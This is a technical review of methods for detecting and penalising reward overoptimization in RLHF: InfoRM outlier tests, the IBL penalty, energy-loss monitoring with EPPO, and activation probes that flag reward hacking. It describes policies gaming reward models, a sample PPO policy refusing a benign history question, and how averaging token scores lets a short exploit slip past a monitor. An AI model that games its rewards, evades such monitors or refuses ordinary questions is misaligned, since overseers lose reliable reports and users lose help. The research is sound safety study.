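A better check appears elsewhere in the paper. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the SFT model's throughout training, and the win rate of policies trained against the ordinary reward model fell markedly late in training. MOP therefore rose during the same period in which quality declined according to an independent judge. The paper does not measure how closely the two coincide, and a developer would want to know whether MOP rises before or after the win rate falls.

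### Mahalanobis, Euclidean and cosine distance

For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm prompts, Miao and colleagues repeated the histogram with two simpler measures, Euclidean and cosine distance. The overoptimized responses formed a separate cluster only with Mahalanobis distance. The three groups overlapped heavily with Euclidean distance, and all three peaked sharply near zero with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

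Euclidean distance can fail, as the two-dimensional example shows. The point (0, 1.6) is 1.6 from the mean, which is less than the root-mean-square distance of SFT responses, 2.06. But its squared Mahalanobis distance is 10.24 and its p-value is 0.006, so the test flags it. SFT responses often deviate from the mean by 1.6 in the first entry but almost never in the second, and Euclidean distance treats both deviations the same. If overoptimization changes something that the SFT model keeps nearly constant, only a distance scaled by the variance will detect it.

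This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers one model and one dataset, and it doesn't show that the Mahalanobis distance would work in every latent space. The researchers conclude that MOP and IBL can only be used with InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding were not a reliable sign of overoptimization.

### IBL, a penalty on distance

IBL subtracts the unsquared distance from the reward during reinforcement learning. The policy maximises

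$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \gamma\, D(s)\,\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty and $s$ is the latent vector of the response. In the two-dimensional example with $\gamma = 0.1$, the point (3, 0) loses 0.15 units of reward and (0, 3) loses 0.6.

With 128 entries, even a typical SFT response has a distance of about 11.3 and loses 1.13 units of reward. An outlier at a distance of 20 loses 2.0, so it needs 0.87 more reward than the typical response to match its score after the penalty.

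Miao and colleagues present IBL as a replacement for the KL penalty. A KL penalty can be high even if the policy only rewords an answer. IBL penalizes rewording only slightly if InfoRM gives both versions similar latent vectors. This gives the policy more freedom, but IBL also misses any change that InfoRM fails to represent.

IBL penalizes each response separately, so the paper's description of it as working on the distribution of responses is slightly misleading. The penalty is lowest at the SFT mean, but in high dimensions hardly any SFT responses lie there. A policy could therefore reduce its penalty by writing responses that are all closer to this mean than the SFT model's. The KL penalty does not favor such responses, because it is zero only if the policy's probabilities match the SFT model's. Whether a policy trained with IBL actually becomes less varied is an open question that a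 measure of diversity would answer.

IBL also requires little compute. The mean and covariance stay fixed during training, so with 128 latent entries the penalty takes about 16,000 multiplications per response. A KL penalty computed over the whole vocabulary handles 30,000 to 150,000 entries for every token and requires running the SFT model on each response.

### The argument from pessimism

The researchers arrived at IBL by observing outliers, but they also argue that it is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, in which a policy maximises a cautious estimate of its reward. The argument builds on *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), which constructs a problem with four possible responses. In this problem, a policy optimised for the most likely reward weights loses at least 0.1 units of reward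 on average, however many comparisons people provide. The loss of a pessimistic policy shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

Miao and colleagues' derivation starts like the one for last-layer uncertainty. It assumes that the reward is linear in the latent vector, $r = \theta \cdot h$, and that the preference data limit how far the true weights $\theta^*$ can be from the learned weights $\hat\theta$:

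$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^{\top}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}\,(\theta^*-\hat\theta) \le B, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}} = \sum_{i} u_i u_i^{\top}$$

where $u_i$ is the latent vector of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Under the worst weights that satisfy this limit, the reward of a response is

$$\hat\theta\cdot h - \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}^{-1}h}$$

The next step replaces $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ with the SFT covariance $\Sigma$. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the SFT model, their difference has twice the covariance of a single draw. $\Sigma_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is then proportional to $\Sigma$, and the constant becomes part of $\gamma$. Finally, measuring the distance from the SFT mean instead of from zero gives the IBL objective.

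An example from Zhu and colleagues helps justify the last step. Suppose the data compare only two responses, at (1, 1) and (1, 0). The comparison contains no information about the first weight, so the uncertainty of the response at (1, 1) can be arbitrarily large when measured from zero. But the first entry is the same for both responses, so it cannot affect the choice between them. The uncertainty is at most 1 when measured from (1, 0). Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common vector in the data as the reference point, and the SFT mean is a reasonable version of this.

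Some of the other assumptions hold less well in the experiments. InfoRM's reward is not linear in the latent vector, because a small neural network computes it. The preference data don't come from the SFT models, because Anthropic's dataset dates from 2022, before any of the four models existed. The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so their latent vectors are unlikely to be independent.

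The paper also assumes that the latent vectors average zero, but its comparison of distances makes this doubtful. If the researchers measured cosine distance from the SFT mean, a peak near zero means that most vectors point in nearly the same direction, so they cannot average zero. The derivation doesn't really need this assumption, though, because subtracting the rejected vector from the chosen one cancels any shared mean, and IBL uses a covariance computed around the mean.

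The paper's mathematics also has a gap, because it treats two different penalties as equal. The pessimistic objective applies one set of worst-case weights to the whole policy, as AdvPO does, while IBL penalises each response separately, which is generally more pessimistic.

The derivation therefore explains why a penalty of this form is sensible, but "equivalent" is too strong. It also gives little reason to prefer IBL to a KL penalty, because Zhu and colleagues regard the usual practice of keeping a policy close to the original model as an approximate form of pessimism too.

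Pessimism does not guarantee a good policy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) constructs an example with three possible responses, where the best one appears in few comparisons. The ordinary estimate prefers a worse response, and the pessimistic estimate does too, because it penalises the best response most heavily for its lack of data.

The preference data can cover a response that is far from the SFT model's outputs. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the first entry records the topic, which both responses to a prompt share, and the second records the tone, which differs between them. The comparisons then determine the weight on tone but contain no information about the weight on topic. With 100 comparisons, the regularised formula from the section on last-layer uncertainty ($\lambda = b = 1$), applied to the differences between chosen and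 rejected vectors, gives a reward uncertainty of 3.00 at (3, 0) and 0.42 at (0, 3). The Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6 respectively, so the two measures rank the points in opposite orders. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers may collect comparisons on the SFT model's own responses or use datasets that pool responses from many models. A pooled dataset can cover responses that the SFT model would never write, and IBL would penalise them even if the reward model scores them accurately.

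### Results of training with IBL

GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM and IBL against policies trained with InfoRM alone and with InfoRM plus a KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the IBL policy won and lost on Anthropic's test prompts, and the rest were ties:

| Model | InfoRM alone, helpfulness | InfoRM alone, harmlessness | InfoRM with KL, helpfulness | InfoRM with KL, harmlessness |
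|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 |

Compared with InfoRM alone, IBL helped mainly on harmlessness prompts, where its margin was 15 to 26 percentage points. On helpfulness prompts, the margin was 3 to 5 points for three of the models and 12 for Mistral-7B. Consistent with this, the win rate against the SFT model with InfoRM alone declined late in training on harmlessness prompts but not on helpfulness prompts, and adding IBL suppressed the decline. The pattern was similar on prompts from outside the training data, where IBL's margin was 18 to 25 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-critical prompts, and 1 to 13 points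 on AlpacaFarm.

The pattern reversed in the comparison with the KL penalty, where IBL won by 34 to 46 points on helpfulness but only 4 to 6 on harmlessness, the prompts where overoptimization was a problem. IBL's main advantage over the KL penalty is that it did not hold the policy back on the helpfulness prompts, where there was little overoptimization to prevent.

The size of this advantage probably depends on the weight of the KL penalty. The researchers tried weights from 0.0001 to 1 and adjusted them by hand. With a weight near the bottom of that range, the KL policy should have been almost as helpful as InfoRM alone, so the weight they chose was presumably a compromise between the two kinds of prompts. Plotting helpfulness against harmlessness for all the weights would give a fairer comparison than a single setting.

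On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM also needed IBL to beat the simplest alternative, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. InfoRM alone lost 29.7 to 37.8 with Qwen2.5-7B and 25.1 to 27.3 with Llama3-8B, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that InfoRM consistently outperforms existing methods. With IBL added, it won 33.9 to 27.1 with Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1 to 18.8 with Llama3-8B.

Another experiment used two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt in training, which makes overoptimization less likely. IBL then outperformed InfoRM alone by 2.3 points on helpfulness and 8.7 on harmlessness. The smaller gain is what one would expect if IBL works by preventing overoptimization rather than by improving responses in general.

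For Llama2-7B, the best penalty strength on harmlessness prompts was $\gamma = 0.1$. With weaker penalties, MOP still rose during training. IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP is based on, so a low MOP in policies trained with IBL is weak evidence that their responses are sound. The win rates are stronger evidence, and GPT-4 also labelled a smaller proportion of these policies' responses as overoptimized.

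Other methods also outperform a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that gradient regularization did so by steering training towards flat regions, where the gradient is small and the reward model tends to be more accurate. This method needs no latent space or reference distribution, and a direct comparison with IBL would be useful.

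IBL and the KL penalty can also be used together. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Miao and colleagues cite for their theory, subtracts both an uncertainty term and a KL penalty in one objective. The IBL experiments only compare one penalty with the other, so they don't show whether adding a weak KL penalty to IBL would stop changes that don't show up in InfoRM's latent space.

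Neither the KL penalty nor IBL corrects the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can move but does not repair the reward the policy optimizes. IBL also only limits movement, which it measures in InfoRM's latent space.

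## Energy loss in the policy's final layer

MOP and IBL only work with InfoRM. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures energy loss in the policy's final layer. This gives one number per response, which a developer can compute without access to the reward model's internals. The researchers found that energy loss rises during reinforcement learning, most of all in overoptimized outputs, and they turned it into a training penalty.

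### What energy loss measures

The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The energy loss of layer $\ell$ is the norm of the hidden state entering it minus the norm of the one leaving it:

$$\Delta E_\ell = \|h_\ell^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1 - \|h_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1$$

Suppose the final layer receives (3, −2, 1) and outputs (1, −1, 0.5). The L1 norms of these vectors, here called their "energy", are 6 and 2.5, so the energy loss is 3.5. The loss is negative if the output has a larger norm than the input. A response's energy loss is the average over its tokens.

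Each layer adds a vector to the one it receives. In the example, the final layer added (−2, 1, −0.5), and each entry has the opposite sign to the matching entry of the input. When energy loss is high, the final layer cancels much of what the earlier layers produced.

Miao and colleagues found that the rise in energy loss during training comes mostly from a smaller output norm. This norm doesn't directly affect the text, because the network rescales the final layer's output to a standard size before computing the token probabilities. Halving every entry of that output would leave the probabilities unchanged. So a smaller norm can't cause bad responses by itself, though it may accompany them.

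The rescaling can also cause errors when reproducing the results. The paper's definition uses the final layer's output before rescaling, but the Hugging Face Transformers library returns a Llama model's last hidden state after rescaling. Subtracting the norms of the last two states the library returns would therefore give a different statistic.

### Evidence for two separate claims

The paper defines the "energy loss phenomenon" by two properties. Energy loss in the final layer gradually increases during reinforcement learning, and an excessive increase indicates reward hacking. The first property describes training runs, but the experiments test the second mainly on single outputs. The definition sets no threshold for an excessive increase.

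The experiments used Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. For dialogue, they used the same training datasets as the IBL experiments. For summarization, they used Reddit's TL;DR data at every stage.

The evidence consistently supports the first claim, with final-layer energy loss rising during PPO for all four models on both tasks. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all eight results would be increases by chance about once in 256 times. But the rise is gradual, unlike the sudden jumps in the CSI and MOP, so a developer can't tell from it when to stop training. Energy loss also rises early in training, when the policy is usually still improving.

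The cause of the rise is also unclear. Training changes both the policy's weights and the text it writes, and either could affect the norms. The paper doesn't report running the trained policy over the SFT model's old responses, which would separate the two effects by keeping the text the same.

For the second claim, the researchers plotted histograms of energy loss for the SFT model's responses, the policy's normal responses and its overoptimized ones, for each model on AlpacaFarm, Anthropic's two datasets and TL;DR. GPT-4 labelled the dialogue responses using the list of symptoms from the InfoRM work. Energy loss increased more for the overoptimized responses than for the normal ones in every model and dataset. Both groups came from the same trained policy, so a change in weights can't explain the difference.

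However, the policy's normal responses also tended to have higher energy loss than the SFT model's. A threshold based on SFT responses would therefore flag some acceptable outputs only because training had changed the policy. In the MOP experiments, by contrast, acceptable responses stayed close to the SFT responses. A developer using energy loss might need to set the threshold using the trained policy's acceptable responses, and identifying those requires labels.

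The paper shows the histograms but doesn't measure their overlap or report an AUROC, recall or false positive rate. A shift that is obvious in a histogram can still be too small for a good detector. Suppose energy loss is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages are 1 apart, the AUROC is 0.76, and a threshold that flags 5% of acceptable responses catches only 26% of overoptimized ones. If the averages are 2 apart, the same threshold catches 64%.

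The evidence from summarization is weaker because GPT-4 could not reliably identify overoptimized summaries. The researchers used outliers in InfoRM's latent space as labels instead, so these histograms mainly show that two detectors, energy loss and InfoRM, agree. Still, two experts agreed with InfoRM's labels on 95% of 200 summaries and with GPT-4's on 97.5% of 200 dialogue responses.

Length could explain some of the difference in energy loss between normal and overoptimized responses. Overoptimized responses are often long, so their average includes many late tokens, which may have different norms from early ones. Comparing responses of equal length would show how much this matters.

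### Why the final layer

Miao and colleagues also measured energy loss in every layer of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, before and after reinforcement learning. The final layer showed the most pronounced and stable pattern on both of Anthropic's datasets. Some earlier layers showed similar trends, but less consistently. They suggest that the final layer is a better indicator because it is closest to the output and captures richer semantic information.

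A large change in a late layer is not specific to reward hacking, because late layers can change most in other kinds of training too. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared a model's hidden states at layers 7, 15 and 23 after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and in its final version, using passages in which the model carries a digit while doing arithmetic. The hidden states changed most at layer 23, just before the model wrote the carried digit. They changed much more in the step to DPO than in the step to the final model, although the DPO version was less accurate than the other two on one of the paper's tests.

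### The theorem

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why energy loss should matter. Many overoptimized responses have little to do with the prompt, like the lecture on human dignity that answered a question about chinchillas. The researchers measure relevance by $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information between the prompt $X$ and the response $Y$, and claim an upper bound on it:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta E_\ell + \alpha_\ell)^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha_\ell = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1 - \mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell^{\mathrm{in}}\|_1$$

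The proof treats the layer as a deterministic function and assumes that the prompt affects the response only through the layer's input and then its output, so the response can't contain more information about the prompt than passes through the layer. In place of the unknown distribution of outputs, the proof uses a Gaussian curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ that depends only on the outputs' norms. The theorem requires only that $\sigma$ be positive.

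A corollary links energy loss to reward hacking. If a response's energy loss is below $-\alpha_\ell$, increasing it lowers the bound. Above that threshold, increasing it raises the bound, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect on relevance remains an open question in that case.

This exception is important because $-\alpha_\ell$ is the average energy loss. The expectation in the theorem is therefore the variance of the energy loss, and the bound doesn't depend on the average. Suppose four responses have energy losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their variance is 1.25, and with $\sigma = 1$ the bound is 1.54 nats. If training adds 10 to every loss, the variance and the bound stay the same. If training instead raises only the last loss, from 4 to 10, the variance becomes 12.5 and the bound rises to 7.17 nats.

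The last case resembles overoptimization, with a few responses far above the rest, and there the theorem allows more relevance rather than less. Fixing $\alpha_\ell$ at its value before training wouldn't help, because the threshold would then be the SFT model's average, and training generally pushes the policy's energy loss above that.

The theorem also fails as stated. Suppose four equally likely prompts each lead to a different answer, so the mutual information is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. Let the hidden states entering the layer be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let the layer halve each of them. The energy loss is always 0.5 because it depends only on the vectors' norms, and these vectors differ only in direction. Its variance is therefore zero, and with $\sigma = 1$ the bound is only 0.92 nats. With $\sigma = 2$ the bound would be 1.61 nats and the inequality would hold, but the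 theorem gives no rule for choosing $\sigma$. The proof is wrong because it treats a probability density as if it could never exceed 1, when the density of a deterministic layer's output is infinitely concentrated at one point.

A second theorem in the paper replaces the energy loss with the output norm:

$$I(X;Y) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|h_\ell^{\mathrm{out}}\|_1^2\big] + \log\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}$$

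This version does fall when the average output norm falls, which better fits what happened in training. But the average matters only because the proof loosens an earlier bound by replacing the variance of the norm with the larger mean square. The proof also contains the same error about densities.

Even if the upper bound were correct, a fall in it would not show that relevance falls. If the bound drops from 7 nats to 5 while the true mutual information stays at 2, the response can remain as relevant as before. In an extreme case, halving every final hidden state would cut the first term of the second bound to a quarter, but the policy would write the same responses with the same probabilities because the hidden states are rescaled after the final layer.

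### Measuring relevance directly

Miao and colleagues therefore needed a separate measurement, and they used a score called contextual dependency strength. It compares a response's perplexity with and without the prompt. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and a value of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y) - \mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

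If a response has a perplexity of 20 without the prompt and 8 with it, the score is 0.6. A generic safety lecture might have perplexities of 10 and 9, which gives a score of 0.1.

The researchers plotted this score against energy loss for three of the models and found that responses with excessive energy loss tended to depend less on the prompt. This is better evidence than the theorem. However, the score can fall even when the response stays relevant. Suppose the response with a score of 0.6 repeats itself word for word, and the repeated half has a perplexity of 1.5 with or without the prompt, because the model can predict it from the first half. The score for the whole response drops to 0.37, although the response is still about the same topic. Energy loss may therefore track repetition as much as irrelevance.

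Falling relevance also explains the summarization results poorly. The paper's example of an overoptimized summary copies several sentences almost verbatim from a post about a breakup. Such a summary is bad because it isn't concise, but it depends heavily on the post, so its mutual information with the prompt should be high. Yet energy loss was higher in overoptimized summaries. The researchers used the dependency score only for dialogue, the task they say it was designed for.

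### EPPO

The energy loss-aware PPO algorithm (EPPO) turns the signal into a penalty. For each prompt $x$, the developer first computes and stores the SFT model's final-layer energy loss. During reinforcement learning, the policy maximises

$$\hat r(y\mid x) = r(y\mid x) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}}(x) - \Delta E^{\mathrm{RLHF}}(x)\big|$$

where $\Delta E^{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the policy's energy loss and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the SFT model's energy loss on a prompt is 3.5 and the policy's is 3.6, then $\eta = 35$ costs the response 3.5 units of reward.

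Because of the absolute value, EPPO penalises decreases too. A response with an energy loss of 3.4 would also incur a penalty of 3.5 units, although nothing in the paper suggests that a low energy loss is harmful. The researchers explain in a footnote that this is equivalent in practice to penalising only increases, because energy loss consistently increases during training. The average does increase, but individual responses can still fall below the SFT value for their prompt. Replacing the absolute difference with $\max(0, \Delta E^{\mathrm{RLHF}} - \Delta E^{\mathrm{SFT}})$ would penalise only increases.

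EPPO only needs one stored number per prompt during reinforcement learning, whereas a KL penalty requires running the SFT model. Like IBL, EPPO also restricts the policy's wording less than a KL penalty does, since very different responses can have the same energy loss. The disadvantage is that a bad response can have a normal energy loss and so not be penalized.

The researchers tuned $\eta$ by hand for each model and task, trying values from 5 to 40. For Llama3-8B, the best values were 35 for dialogue and 25 for summaries, though nearby values performed similarly. These values may not transfer to other models, because the penalty depends on the scale of the hidden states.

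### How well EPPO works

GPT-4 compared the EPPO policy's responses with those of policies trained with other methods, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost with Llama3-8B; the rest were ties. EPPO and the other methods that used a reward model all used an ordinary one, except InfoRM, WARM and the ensembles.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
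|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 72 – 9 | 69 – 11 | 62 – 14 | 81 – 9 |
| PPO | 76 – 7 | 78 – 10 | 68 – 12 | 66 – 13 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 59 – 11 | 46 – 21 | 51 – 20 | 57 – 18 |
| PPO with length penalty | 69 – 9 | 52 – 18 | 58 – 16 | 46 – 22 |
| Ensemble, mean | 64 – 9 | 66 – 11 | 57 – 16 | 52 – 20 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 48 – 15 | 63 – 13 | 45 – 23 | 56 – 18 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 59 – 10 | 64 – 12 | 49 – 21 | 40 – 24 |
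| WARM | 56 – 11 | 57 – 15 | 53 – 19 | 43 – 23 |
| InfoRM | 40 – 21 | 48 – 20 | 39 – 25 | 38 – 25 |

EPPO's margins over PPO are largest on dialogue, partly because PPO did badly there. EPPO beat the PPO policy by more than it beat the SFT model on all three dialogue datasets, which suggests that PPO had lost whatever it gained early in training.

The KL penalty is a more useful comparison. Miao and colleagues trained policies with five KL weights from 0.0001 to 0.5, and EPPO beat all of them on both AlpacaFarm and the summaries, by 31 and 39 points against the best weight for each dataset. Two human experts who didn't know which method had produced each response also preferred EPPO to the KL penalty, by 49 to 19 on AlpacaFarm and 51 to 20 on the summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, gave similar results as a judge.

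The advantage was smaller with some other models. With Mistral-7B, EPPO beat the KL penalty only 36 to 34 on harmlessness and 38 to 26 on helpfulness. With DeepSeek-7B, the results were 46 to 23 and 59 to 12. The paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so a two-point margin is weak evidence that EPPO is better.

The comparison with ensembles was probably not entirely fair. The researchers trained policies against the ensembles with PPO, apparently without a KL penalty. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, conservative ensembles stopped overoptimization under PPO only when combined with a small KL penalty. A fairer comparison would add that penalty when training against the ensembles.

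InfoRM was the strongest competing method overall. EPPO beat it by 13 to 28 points, even though EPPO used an ordinary reward model and did not correct its errors. The two methods also work together. With InfoRM as the reward model for both, EPPO beat ordinary PPO by 60 to 15 on harmlessness and by 22 to 29 points on the other datasets.

More direct evidence also indicates that EPPO reduces overoptimization. Responses that GPT-4 labeled as overoptimized filled the upper end of PPO's energy-loss histograms, but on AlpacaFarm they disappeared from EPPO's. GPT-4 labeled the responses without access to their energy loss, so its labels are an independent check. Ordinary PPO's win rate against the SFT model fell late in training, while EPPO's did not. EPPO's responses also produced fewer outliers in InfoRM's latent space.

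One of the paper's sample questions is why serial killers evaded the police for so long in the 1970s and 1980s. The PPO policy refused to answer and urged the user to disconnect from the internet and seek help. The policy with a length penalty also refused, but more briefly. The policy with a KL penalty wrote vaguely about the justice system. The EPPO policy discussed understaffed police departments, limited technology and low public awareness, but its printed answer opens with an irrelevant clause about the origins of religious beliefs, so it still shows some of the problem EPPO is meant to solve.

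These results show that the penalty is useful, but not that its benefit depends on using final-layer energy loss. Any penalty that keeps the policy somewhat close to the SFT model might help if it constrains the wording less than KL does. Penalising the norm change in a middle layer would be a simple control. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from limiting the policy's change from the SFT model in general.

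### The entropy interpretation

Miao and colleagues also interpret EPPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Such methods reward a policy for keeping its choices varied, which encourages exploration and can stabilise training. A second corollary applies the bound on mutual information to the entropy of the responses, $\mathcal{H}(Y)$. They argue that EPPO stops this entropy from falling too far by limiting energy loss.

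The corollary assumes that the prompt determines the response. Mutual information is $\mathcal{H}(Y) - \mathcal{H}(Y\mid X)$, so under this assumption the second term is zero and mutual information equals $\mathcal{H}(Y)$. But entropy regularization concerns $\mathcal{H}(Y\mid X)$, which measures how varied the responses to a single prompt are. A policy that always gives the same answer to a given question, but a different answer to each question, can have a high $\mathcal{H}(Y)$ with none of the variety that helps exploration. The assumption also doesn't match the experiments, in which the policy sampled its responses at random during PPO.

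The corollary inherits the first theorem's other problems. EPPO may still preserve variety, but showing this would require measuring the entropy of the policy's token probabilities during training.

### Other statistics of the policy's activations

No independent replication or critique of the energy-loss experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. Wang and colleagues include the method in their survey, but the main evidence for it still comes from the team that proposed it. Studies of other internal statistics help show what a convincing test would need.

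Detecting overoptimization from a policy's activations requires a comparison with healthy training, because successful reinforcement learning also changes them. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared four pairs of roughly 7-billion-parameter models before and after further training. They estimated the importance of each connection between components by multiplying the signal it carries by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change without the connection. They call the average importance activation intensity.

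On the MATH dataset, activation intensity over the first part of each answer (a tenth of the average length) rose by 19% in a DeepSeek model trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO, and by 14% in a Mistral model trained with PPO. It barely changed in a Qwen model trained with DPO. On a set of college maths problems, however, the DeepSeek model's intensity fell slightly at three of the four answer lengths tested. The analysis used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, so the changes occurred in good outputs. Energy loss is a different measure, but it too could rise as a normal effect of training.

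A control run for energy loss would train a policy for just as long against a reward it can't easily exploit. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, but with changes in the weights instead of activations. It extracts the main directions in which training moves the weights and measures how consistent they remain over the run. Both the top direction and the top five drifted more in reward-hacking runs than in clean ones. Because clean runs change the weights too, this is stronger evidence of a link with reward hacking than a rise in energy loss during one kind of training.

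Repeated runs also matter. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B several times with the same recipe but different random seeds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and recorded which features in two layers were active together. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and compared models by the share of links that appeared in only one of them.

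After supervised fine-tuning, the model differed from the original by about 6% on this measure, while two fine-tuned models that differed only in their seed were 3.4 to 3.8% apart. Fine-tuning therefore had a detectable effect, but the difference between reruns was more than half as large. After GRPO, the policy's distance from the original was within the range of differences between reruns, even though the policy had improved at its task. Chen and colleagues stress that this result does not rule out a change. The GRPO training was also light, at 100 to 300 steps.

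They found another false signal by comparing with the original model. After GRPO, the top 1% of features received over 40% of the total link weight, but the original model had nearly the same concentration. Without that comparison, the concentration could look like an effect of reinforcement learning. The energy-loss experiments do compare each policy with its SFT model, but they don't show how much the results vary across reruns. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their null hypothesis, $k$ reruns alone can't support a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect, so reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 reruns.

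An experiment also needs a starting model that has not been through reinforcement learning, because earlier training of this kind could mask new reward hacking or interact with it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses such models so that any reward hacking comes from the experiment itself. The energy-loss experiments meet this requirement, because the researchers fine-tuned pretrained base models themselves.

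A detector could also use the variety of hidden states within a response. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures this with effective rank, roughly the number of directions the hidden states use substantially. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2. If their shares of the total strength are 95% and 5%, the usual formula, the exponential of the entropy of the shares, gives 1.22. The paper uses effective rank and how quickly it changes to track exploration during reinforcement learning, but the measure could plausibly detect padding too, because a response that keeps restating one idea might have a low effective rank for its length. A concise answer to a simple question could also have a low effective rank, so a detector would need to account for length and task.

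## Monitors trained on activations from known reward hacking

Energy loss and the outlier tests in InfoRM's latent space treat the SFT model's responses as normal and flag responses that differ from them. A developer who already has examples of reward hacking can instead train a classifier to recognise it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor from probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations. The monitor scores each token as the model generates it.

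### From two adapters to one score

The researchers trained two LoRA adapters for each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They trained the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a 2025 dataset by Taylor and colleagues in which the responses to harmless tasks exploit weaknesses in the grading method. They trained the control adapter on Stanford Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

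The researchers then recorded the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, for every token at the last four layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer on the activations from both adapters. In its standard form, a sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a vector of features $f$ and tries to reconstruct $h$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

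ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts, which single entries of $h$ rarely do. Each layer has 8,000 features, about twice the number of entries in Llama's residual stream, although the paper describes them as a lower-dimensional representation.

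Next, a program standardises the features and reduces them to a shorter vector $z$ with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which they vary most. A logistic regression for each layer $\ell$ converts $z$ into a probability that token $t$ came from the hack adapter. The score of a response is the average over its tokens and the monitored layers:

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell\cdot z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}p_{t,\ell}$$

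Here $\mathcal L$ is the set of layers and $\mathcal T$ is the set of tokens. If three tokens score 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 at one layer and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 at another, both layers average 0.6, so $P = 0.6$. The monitor flags a response if $P$ is at least 0.5.

Averaging the token scores makes the result stable but can hide a short exploit. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, and the 30 tokens in the exploit score 0.95 while the others score 0.1. The average is only 0.185, so the monitor does not flag the response.

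The PCA step also mixes the features together again, and the paper does not identify which features indicate reward hacking. It also does not compare the monitor with a classifier that uses the raw activations, so it's unclear whether the autoencoders improve detection.

### Agreement with GPT-4o

Wilhelm and colleagues used separate parts of the data to train the autoencoders, train the classifiers and evaluate the monitor. They also trained adapters on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples came from School of Reward Hacks and the rest from Alpaca. They did not train the monitor on activations from these adapters. Its average score rose with the share of hacking data, almost steadily for Falcon and Llama and less steadily for Qwen.

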